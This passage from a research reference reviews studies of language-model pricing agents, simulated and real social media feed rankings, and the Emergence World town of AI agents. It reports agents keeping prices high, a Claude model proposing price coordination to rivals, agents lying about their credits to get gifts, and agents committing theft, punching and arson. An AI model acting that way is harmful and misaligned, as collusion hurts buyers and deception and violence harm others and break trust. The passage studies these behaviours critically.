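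Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit wording" then repeated that aim, while the "undercutting wording" encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Neither suggested cooperating with the competitor or avoiding price wars. The researchers ran 21 simulations with each version, each lasting 300 periods.

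Prices ended up above the competitive level with both wordings, but they were much higher with the profit wording. Some of those prices exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, for an index of 0.55.

Fish and colleagues asked agents with each wording whether charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and the agents answered yes every time. The undercutting wording therefore gave the agents no new information, but it still changed what customers paid. A manager reviewing the two versions might have considered them equivalent.

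A firm that tests its agent only against a copy of that agent could also choose the wrong wording. Sellers earned more when both used the profit wording than when both used the undercutting wording. But when one seller used each, the seller with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. The utilitarian AI in Fernandes and colleagues' population had a similar problem, since it did best when everyone else used it too.

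Fish and colleagues also added to the prompt that profit received sooner is better than profit received later. Average prices hardly changed. This isn't very surprising, because high prices can persist at any discount factor *δ* above about 0.39, and the new instruction didn't specify how much to discount later profit.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 27.2, which gives an index of only 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, they would have earned about 32.5 each, so uneven or excessive prices must have reduced their profit.

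### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

They then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They rewound finished simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences, and let it choose a price again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Plans to avoid price wars therefore seem to raise prices, though the increase is small next to the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

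The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. With the profit wording, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next period. If large cuts had the same proportional effect, a seller charging 1.925 would still gain by cutting to 1.65. The agents may therefore have overestimated the risk of a price war. However, this estimate comes from ordinary price changes, and a deliberate large cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

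The wording of the instructions also affected profits in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same amount, *v*, to both. The highest bidder won and paid its bid, so competition should push bids up to *v* and profits down to zero. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each earned an average of 0.115*v* per auction, while those told that higher bids win more often each earned 0.006*v*. Two bidders who always bid almost nothing would earn about 0.5*v* each, so the more profitable wording produced only about a quarter of the possible gain.

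### Training the agents on a different goal

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changed the goal itself. They trained one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma. The self-interested copy's examples maximised its own payoff. The moral copy's examples maximised

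0.5 × own payoff + 0.5 × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

Suppose two players get 65 each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 90. A self-interested player who expects the other to cooperate will defect, to get 90 rather than 65. The moral formula scores defection at 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 25 = 57.5 and cooperation at 65, so the moral player cooperates.

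Lu and colleagues then put the agents in the pricing market, using wording based on Fish and colleagues' two versions. The table shows average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

| Seller | Rival | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested | Self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |
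| Self-interested | Moral | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Moral | Self-interested | 1.683 | 1.490 |

The moral pair charged the least with either wording. In the mixed market with the profit wording, the moral agent tended to settle on a price and keep it, while the self-interested agent charged slightly less and earned more.

But the wording still affected prices more than the training did. Replacing two self-interested agents with two moral ones lowered prices by 0.09 with the profit wording and 0.04 with the undercutting wording, while switching the wording changed the same agents' prices by 0.20 to 0.25. These comparisons rest on about three runs each, so the small differences between goals could be partly due to chance.

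It is also unclear why the moral agents charged less. Lu and colleagues consider their low prices consistent with the moral goal, but the formula is based on what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, and it ignores the buyers. In a single round of this market, two sellers who followed it exactly would charge about 1.71, well above the competitive price, whereas the moral agents charged 1.436, which is below the competitive price. They may have learned to be generous in general instead of learning the formula, in which case the goal their developers wrote down would not have predicted their prices.

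### Other models, more sellers and mixed agents

Keppo and colleagues tested how well prices stay high when the sellers differ. They used a smaller open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and ran each version of the experiment ten times. Two patient agents (*δ* = 0.95) charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two agents that cared only about immediate profit charged the competitive price. When one agent of each kind was paired, prices were 10% above the competitive price.

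Hiding the rival's past prices from one agent reduced the increase to 7%. In their theory, a seller is more tempted to cut its price if the other might not notice. With the profits from the table above, lowering the chance of detection from 100% to 25% raises the patience needed to maintain the monopoly price from 0.39 to 0.72. An agent paired with a Q-learning algorithm never settled on a stable price, and prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Pairing models of different sizes had little effect on prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

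More sellers also made high prices harder to maintain, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the study's percentages. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and prices with five sellers were only 3% above that. But the competitive price falls as more firms enter, so the table uses the competitive price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

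| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

Three sellers charged exactly what a single owner of all three firms would have charged. Five sellers never reached a stable price within 1,000 periods, but they still charged noticeably more than they would have in a competitive market.

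Another model, GPT-5-mini, produced more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn about 24, an index of only 0.14, so customers would pay 57% more and the sellers would gain little. Two impatient agents charged 1.05 and would have earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. Both pairs pursued profit badly, so their prices reflect the model's mistakes as much as its goal.

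Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every period from a full record of past prices kept prices high. When agents instead worked from summaries, updated their pricing only occasionally and faced copies of themselves, they moved towards the competitive price. A company could therefore test a model and its instructions, then get a different result by changing how often the model runs.

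Companies may also use software to rewrite the instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly revised the agents' shared instructions to increase profit. Total profits didn't change significantly, but high prices became more stable, and the behaviour carried over to markets not used in the revisions.

Most of these experiments don't let agents talk to each other, though real sellers' agents might be able to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business. The model proposed to its rivals that they all charge the same prices, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

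### Measures against high prices

GPT-4's answer about whether it would collude did not predict what GPT-4 agents did in the market. Fish and colleagues asked it through ChatGPT, as a cautious merchant might, and the answer was that it would not.

Telling the agents not to collude works better, at least for some models. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini agents, prices fell close to the cost of production in three of four pairings. But the sellers then earned almost nothing, so a firm would have little reason to keep the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that a regulator could verify it.

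*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three measures against collusion using DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording, although prices were lower overall than GPT-4's. With the undercutting wording, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. A warning in the instructions reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Charging the sellers expected damages, which grow with the amount they overcharge, brought prices close to the competitive level and left no significant difference between the two wordings. Adding a third seller that set random prices had the strongest effect.

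Changing what the agents earn therefore worked better than warning them. Garra could compute the competitive price from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it before calculating an overcharge. Current law may not provide for such damages either. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, collusion generally requires an agreement, so high prices from algorithms that never communicate are usually legal.

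### What happened at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is Stephanie Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Stations that adopted pricing software increased their profit margins only if they had competitors nearby. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software.

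This pattern supports the central concern of the simulations. The gains appeared only where software could weaken competition. If the software had just been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern also fits the finding that mixing pricing methods makes high prices harder to maintain, although a station that sets prices by hand is not much like a Q-learning algorithm.

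The study does not confirm that the stations' software learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did. Software that learned as slowly as those algorithms, and only from hourly prices, would still be learning after a century. The high prices may instead come from the software supplier's goal. *Learning to Charge More* cites a theoretical result that a company selling pricing software to competing firms does best with a design that raises the whole industry's profit. If that explains the stations' prices, a simulation of independent learners would correctly warn of high prices but misidentify their cause.

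Researchers also cannot infer from margins at petrol stations how much language models would raise prices, or whether a sentence in their instructions would matter as much as it did for GPT-4. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that researchers still dispute how much of a threat self-learning algorithms pose in other markets. Airlines including Delta have begun using generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues, but Keppo and colleagues found that such systems were too new to have produced enough public data for a field study.

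## News feed ranking: simulated platforms and field experiments

Field data on language models that set prices are still scarce, but researchers have tested new ranking rules for social media feeds both in simulations and on thousands of real people, sometimes using nearly the same rule in both. The AI's goal here is the ranking formula.

Most of this work concerns US politics, and often affective polarisation, which means disliking the other party's supporters and favouring one's own. A popular remedy is bridging ranking, which promotes posts likely to appeal to both sides. To find such posts, a ranker can count or predict approval from each party, or score their text for qualities such as compassion and reasoning.

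### Three feeds on a simulated day

In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) based 500 agents on Twitter users who had answered a large US election survey in 2020. The survey supplied each agent's age, politics, news sources and frequency of social media use, and a language model added a name and a personality. If a respondent never discussed politics online, the agent's description left politics out.

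The simulation covers roughly one day in July 2020. Some agents pick a news story from a list of 15 and post it with a comment. Agents then take turns reading their feeds, where they can like posts or comment on them. These reactions change the ranking that later agents see. The researchers compared three rules:

- The "followed accounts" feed shows posts from the 30 accounts an agent follows, which tend to share its politics, and ranks them by likes and comments.
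- The "all accounts" feed ranks everyone's posts in the same way.
- The "bridging" feed ranks everyone's posts by how many likes they get from the party opposed to the author's.

They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how rude a text is. For contact between the parties they used the E–I index:

E–I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

*E* is the number of interactions between parties (external) and *I* is the number within them (internal). The index ranges from −1, when all interactions are within parties, to 1, when all are between parties. The share of interactions that cross party lines is (1 + index) / 2, so an index of −0.70 means 15%. The table gives these shares.

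| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across parties | Likes across parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| All accounts | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

Showing everyone's popular posts increased contact between the parties but also made the conversation more toxic. Agents replied to posts that upset them, and their replies pushed those posts further up the feed. With bridging ranking, contact rose much more and toxicity fell.

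The rise in cross-party likes is weak evidence, though, because the bridging formula rewards those likes directly. The fall in toxicity is more informative, since the formula doesn't include toxicity. But Törnberg and colleagues warn that training makes language models more polite than real users. They also simulated only one day, which is too short for people to learn what the algorithm rewards and adapt their posts to it.

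### Six changes to a growing network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let the follower network grow during the simulation. At each of 10,000 steps, one of 500 agents may write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone. The agent's feed has ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from other accounts. Posts from other accounts are more likely to appear if they have been widely reposted.

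Across five runs of this baseline, the E–I index for follower ties averaged −0.84, meaning only about 8% of ties crossed party lines. The top 10% of users had at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11), but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

The researchers then tried six changes, again with five runs each.

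| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | much more equal attention, but extremity counts for more |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | 132 | somewhat more equal attention |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | little change |
| Bridging ranking, based on the text | 168 | more ties across parties, and extremity counts for less |
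| No follower or repost counts | 190 | more following and reposting |
| No user biographies | 192 | little change |

Showing the newest posts first made follower counts less unequal, reducing their Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51. In the baseline, a repost makes a post more visible, which brings its author more reposts and followers. A chronological feed breaks that loop. But it also strengthened the link between users' extremity and their influence, possibly because extreme posts stand out more when the algorithm no longer favours popular ones.

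Bridging ranking raised the share of ties across parties from about 8% to 13% (an E–I index of −0.84 to −0.74). This was the largest improvement of the six, but still small. One of the five baseline runs also scored −0.74, so a researcher who ran each version once might have seen no difference. Bridging ranking also made attention slightly more unequal, because a few high-scoring posts got most of the visibility.

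Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come from the basic structure of social media, since they appear even without a recommendation algorithm. But their baseline includes an algorithm that fills half of each feed, favouring popular posts, so the chronological version, which removes it, is a better test of the claim. In that version, the parties stayed just as separate and extreme users gained influence, which supports the claim, but much of the inequality disappeared.

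They also describe their results as upper bounds, because no real platform would go as far as they did. That claim seems too strong for the four ranking changes, each of which affected only the five posts from accounts the agent didn't follow. A real platform could rerank the rest of the feed too.

### News added, moved up or credited to celebrities

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get people to engage with reliable news. They created 15,000 agents and kept the 13,835 that acted at least once. Each agent had a name, age, gender and level of education, but no stated political views. At each of 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini read a feed of 40 real tweets on the agent's behalf and chose which to like, repost or comment on and which authors to follow.

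The researchers randomly assigned each agent to one of five feeds. In the celebrity feed, news posts appeared under names such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James. In the upranked feed, news posts took the first and third positions.

| Feed | News posts out of 40 | News engagements per step | News share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.23 | 7.6% |
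| Four added | 4.5 | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 2.5 | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top | 2.5 | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving two news posts to the top of the feed increased engagement with news by 1.62 actions per step, about seven times the 0.23 expected if they were in random places. The difference was mainly due to position. In the unchanged feed, the first three posts received 70% of all actions, and agents reacted to fewer than 1% of posts from the eleventh place down. A post in a random place lands in the top three only 7.5% of the time. At the very top, ordinary posts got 0.99 actions each and news posts got 0.94, so almost any post would have drawn as much engagement there.

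People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one block of text. The result may therefore mostly reflect how GPT-4o-mini processes long inputs. Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the result and suggest simulations that separate a post's rank from its place in the prompt.

The celebrity effect came mainly from reposts and follows. The follows are hardly a gain for news, because the agent is following the post's apparent author, such as Taylor Swift, rather than a news outlet such as Reuters. Li and colleagues also found similar effects across ages, genders and levels of education. This is weak evidence that real groups would respond alike, because the same model simulates every agent and the groups differ only in a line or two of the prompt.

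This simulation is also more like a very large survey than a social network, because agents can't write new posts and their clicks don't affect the feeds they see later. It can therefore estimate first reactions to a feed, but not the feedback loops that drive the other two simulations.

### The comparison with YouTube users

Li and colleagues compared their results with a field experiment from 2024, in which Xudong Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendation algorithm to show people more news. The two studies added different amounts of news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its "dose":

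efficiency = rise in news share of engagement / rise in news share of the feed

For YouTube, engagement means videos watched. All the rises are in percentage points.

| | Rise in news share of the feed | Rise in news share of engagement | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

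The direction is the same and the efficiencies look close, but this is weak evidence about whether the agents behave like people. Agents that clicked at random would have an efficiency of 1, since their engagement would match whatever the feed contained. The agents who got four news posts scored only slightly above that.

The simulated efficiency also falls as the dose rises. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 1.02 at the dose the YouTube users got, and the simulation would predict a rise of about 12 points, when the actual rise was 16. That would still be a respectable forecast, but not as close a match as 1.33 against 1.36.

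The result also depends on how one measures the dose. Yu and colleagues reported a difference of 8.73 points in recommended news, which would make the YouTube efficiency 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the difference as 11.99 points from the same data, so that the dose and the effect covered the same people and days. This is sensible, but YouTube's recommendations respond to what people watch. Part of the 11.99 points may therefore result from people watching more news, and the simulation has no equivalent of this feedback.

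Watching a video is also different from liking or reposting a tweet. People watch many things they would never repost, and they can like a headline without reading the story.

Most importantly, the comparison covers only adding news. The largest simulated effect came from moving news to the top, with an efficiency of about 8, and Li and colleagues knew of no comparable experiment on people. They say a stronger test would be to make predictions with the simulation first and then run an experiment on people.

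### Five rankers on real feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings in a six-month field experiment. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, add or remove posts in their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election.

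Three of the rankers came from a competition judged by experts, and the organisers chose the two that use Perspective API:

- "Uprank bridging" moves up posts that score well on bridging qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- "Uprank bridging, downrank toxic" also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- "Challenging stereotypes" replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
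- "Diverse approval" replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- "Add news" inserts posts from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

The table shows the change relative to normal feeds. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

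| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Add news | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |
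| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** |

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny and would move a person of average polarisation to about the 49th percentile. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth.

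The evidence for even this small effect is not very strong. The change in the warmth gap is significant only at the 10% level. The result for the full polarisation index, which also covers how comfortable people are with having friends from each party, is stronger, but the estimate is only a little over twice its standard error. It would not be significant after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. Only 53% of participants completed either of the two later surveys, although the rate was about the same with and without the new rankers.

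The result is more credible because all five estimates point in the same direction and the researchers had planned in advance to pool them. The differences between rankers are too uncertain to show which is best.

The effects on time spent are easier to detect. The average participant used X on a desktop computer for only about three minutes a day, so an extra 0.32 minutes is a rise of roughly 11%. Time on Facebook fell by about 7%, and time on Reddit also fell. Across the three platforms, time spent fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. In its own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

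People also reported slightly worse experiences, such as seeing more content they considered bad for the world or learning less that was useful. The team suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be unpleasant, or that the rankers needed more testing with users. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

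### Hostile posts and chronological feeds

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed a narrower part of the feed. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. Such posts made up about a tenth of what their 1,256 participants saw on X. After three days of normal use, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and others saw more of them for a week.

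People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported changes in anger and sadness, but these had faded by the end of the experiment. The effect on feelings towards the other party is more convincing because showing people fewer posts and showing them more had opposite effects, but both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that run from about 0.2 to more than 4 degrees. Engagement did not change significantly.

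Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with this 2.1, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked people only how they felt about the other party. Stray and colleagues' longer experiment measured the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party, and that gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own.

Earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found no detectable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues recount that researchers gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The ranking team attributes the difference in results to the fact that these experiments tested other changes. For instance, showing people more posts from the other side does not necessarily mean showing them more posts that bridge the divide.

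An experiment on X suggests another possible reason, at least for chronological feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their political opinions became more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect on users' views or on whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

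The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Similarly, in the invented feed at the start of this reference, switching to a better goal after the second round no longer helps Ben and Cleo. The Meta experiments turned the algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they could not rule out that it had shaped their views earlier. Even so, Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on partisanship in either group.

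### Simulated and measured effects compared

The table matches each change to the feed with the closest experiment on people. Polarisation is again in standard deviations.

| Change to the feed | Simulated users | Real users | Same outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | attention more equal, parties just as separate, extremity counts for more | no detectable effect on polarisation; little change in whom X users follow | partly, for following |
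| Posts that both parties approve of | comments across parties rise from 5.5% to 66.5%; toxicity falls from 0.09 to 0.07 | polarisation −0.011, not significant | no |
| Posts with bridging language | ties across parties rise from 8% to 13% | polarisation −0.015, not significant; −0.042 if toxic posts also move down | no |
| More from the other side | little change in ties | no detectable effect on polarisation when Facebook users saw fewer like-minded sources | no |
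| More news | news share of actions rises by 7 to 11 points | news share of YouTube viewing rises by 16 points; polarisation −0.044 | roughly, for clicks and viewing |
| News near the top | news share of actions rises by 40 points | no comparable experiment | – |
| News under celebrities' names | news share of actions rises by 14 points | no comparable experiment | – |
| Hostile political posts moved down | not simulated | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | – |

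The gap in the second row between a large simulated effect and almost no real-life effect does not show that the simulation failed, because the two studies measured different outcomes and used different rankers. Törnberg and colleagues did not simulate attitudes, and people may comment on the other side's posts without liking that side any better. The simulated ranker counted actual likes from the other party, while the real one used a language model's guesses about what each party would value. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check those guesses.

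The apparent match in the fourth row is equally weak evidence of success. Real people's attitudes and the simulated network both stayed the same, but either could have changed without the other.

Comparing whom people follow is fairer, but the results seem to conflict. A chronological feed transformed the simulated network but had little effect on following among people who switched to it on X. However, the simulated users built their network under a chronological feed, while the real users already had a network when they switched. Larooij and Törnberg's result may therefore be a reasonable guide to new platforms but not to established ones. They could test this by starting a 5,000-step run with the baseline feed and switching to the chronological feed halfway through.

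The most serious gap in the simulations is in the last row, because none of the three tested moving hostile posts down the feed, and some of the best evidence from real users concerns this change. Language-model agents may be badly suited to simulating it if they are too polite to write hostile posts or be provoked by them.

Simulated users never get bored or leave. In Li and colleagues' study, the model reads all 40 posts at every step, so it can't predict time spent on the platform, which is probably the first thing a platform's owners would ask about. A generic simulated platform also couldn't have predicted that the same rankers would raise use of X and lower use of Facebook. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their model leaves out user experience, which got worse in the field.

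Simulations have the advantage that they can change the ranking for a whole platform, whereas these field experiments changed it only for scattered individuals. If a whole platform changed its ranking, people might share different things, and politicians and journalists might write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits larger. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation does change the feed for everyone, and bridging ranking still left 87% of ties within parties. But the simulation's agents don't adapt their writing to what the algorithm rewards, so it leaves out the effect that Stray and colleagues consider potentially the most important.

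It is now possible to compare simulated users directly with real ones. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares, and they plan to release the data after anonymising it. Researchers could show simulated users the same posts, apply the same five rankers and compare simulated clicks with real ones. They could also ask the simulated users the polarisation questions before and after, to see whether the simulation predicts an effect as small as the one in real people.

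## Emergence World: the same town run by different language models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) changed the simulated agents themselves, whereas the social media simulations changed only the ranking formula. The researchers, who work at the company Emergence AI, built a town whose only residents are language-model agents. They ran five versions with the same jobs, rules and starting conditions, and changed only the model that decides what the agents do. The goal system here is therefore each model's trained dispositions, which may lead it to share its money, pass a law or burn down the library.

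The agents do get written instructions, but these are the same in every town and too vague to determine which outcomes are better. Each agent's ultimate goal is to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", which an agent could pursue by writing essays or by stealing.

Each town had ten agents and was meant to run for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent in the first, Grok 4.1 Fast in the second, Gemini 3 Flash in the third and GPT-5-mini in the fourth. The fifth town mixed all four models.

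### How the town works

At the start of an agent's turn, the software assembles a prompt with the agent's role, personality, memories, relationships, location and needs. The model responds by calling tools for actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message or casting a vote, and the software updates the town. There are more than 120 tools, and many work only in a particular place. For example, agents vote at the town hall and do research at the library.

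Agents have three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary they write themselves, and labels for their relationships with other agents. A conflict can therefore still affect how one agent treats another a week later, which an hour-long test would miss.

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also ask for gifts or steal. A theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits.

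Agents also need "influence", which they can restore by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, or asserting physical dominance. The prompt lists punching as one way to assert dominance, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The tool descriptions for punching, theft and arson also call these acts illegal or criminal, but the arson description reserves the tool for characters bent on "destruction, revenge, or chaos", which sounds like guidance for playing a role.

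Some of the roles also encourage trouble. The conflict mediator, an agent named Anchor, is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist, Blackbox, is instructed to "take what you can".

The town starts with a constitution of five articles, which the agents can amend. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. Proposals can change the rules, add a tool, or create or delete an agent. A separate language model carries out the ones that pass. Agents can file complaints at a police station, but nothing happens to the accused.

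### Counting crimes and lies

Akkil and colleagues use eleven indicators. Most are counts or shares, such as the number of survivors, the share of votes in favour of proposals and the number of new constitutional articles. The crime count includes every successful punch, theft and arson, but not threats or failed attempts.

Lies are harder to count because there is no tool for lying. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deceptions, then checked these against the town's records. Typically, an agent tells several others that it has no credits left and will shut down unless somebody sends one, but the ledger shows that it still has some.

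Of the 28 flags in the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12. They contradicted 7, and the other 9 could not be checked. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about thefts and fires. The confirmed counts are still rough, because the classifier could miss subtle lies and a single lie told to five agents counts as five.

### What happened in each town

The crime totals and vote ranges come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other figures come from the paper.

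| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Votes in favour | New articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 98% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 55–85% | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 55–85% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after about 7 days | 2 | no votes | 0 | 0 |

The Claude agents began to legislate on the first day. Their early laws included a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98% approval. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may explain part of the Claude agents' high rate. A proposal passes automatically once it has six votes besides the proposer's, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. Voting may often have ended before the last three agents voted,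 so the figures would omit any who opposed a proposal but were slow to vote.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions, but it had ten living agents for the full 15 days. Its rate was 1.2 deceptions a day, compared with about one a day in the Grok town. The researchers excluded another 11 flagged cases because they came from experiments in which Claude agents spread false claims to see who would believe them.

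The timing of these lies matters more than their number. Akkil and colleagues argue that early data might predict later outcomes, because the towns' paths diverged visibly within the first week. This is true of crime, but the classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a one-week test would have found neither crime nor lying there.

The Grok and Gemini towns both had roughly 46 crimes a day, and crimes made up similar shares of all actions, 4.6% in the Grok town and 5.3% in the Gemini town. Yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died, so crime probably didn't cause the deaths. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the logs and concluded that the Grok agents had apparently run out of energy, in some cases while they still had credits to spend. They also found that the criminals gained nothing of value from their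 crimes.

The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they died too, because they didn't do what they needed to survive. Akkil and colleagues label this town "dysfunction", but they define that category as having an intact population. By their definitions, the town collapsed, as the Grok town did.

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. These early incidents count against the researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026), that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

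### The mixed town

The mixed town tests whether a model behaves the same way alongside other models. The table shows rule-breaking as a share of each model's actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini | Anchor, Flora, Mira | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | Anvil, Blackbox, Genome | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 0.4% | 0.5% |

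Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. These figures may be unreliable, because the company's summary gives 352 crimes for the same town, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

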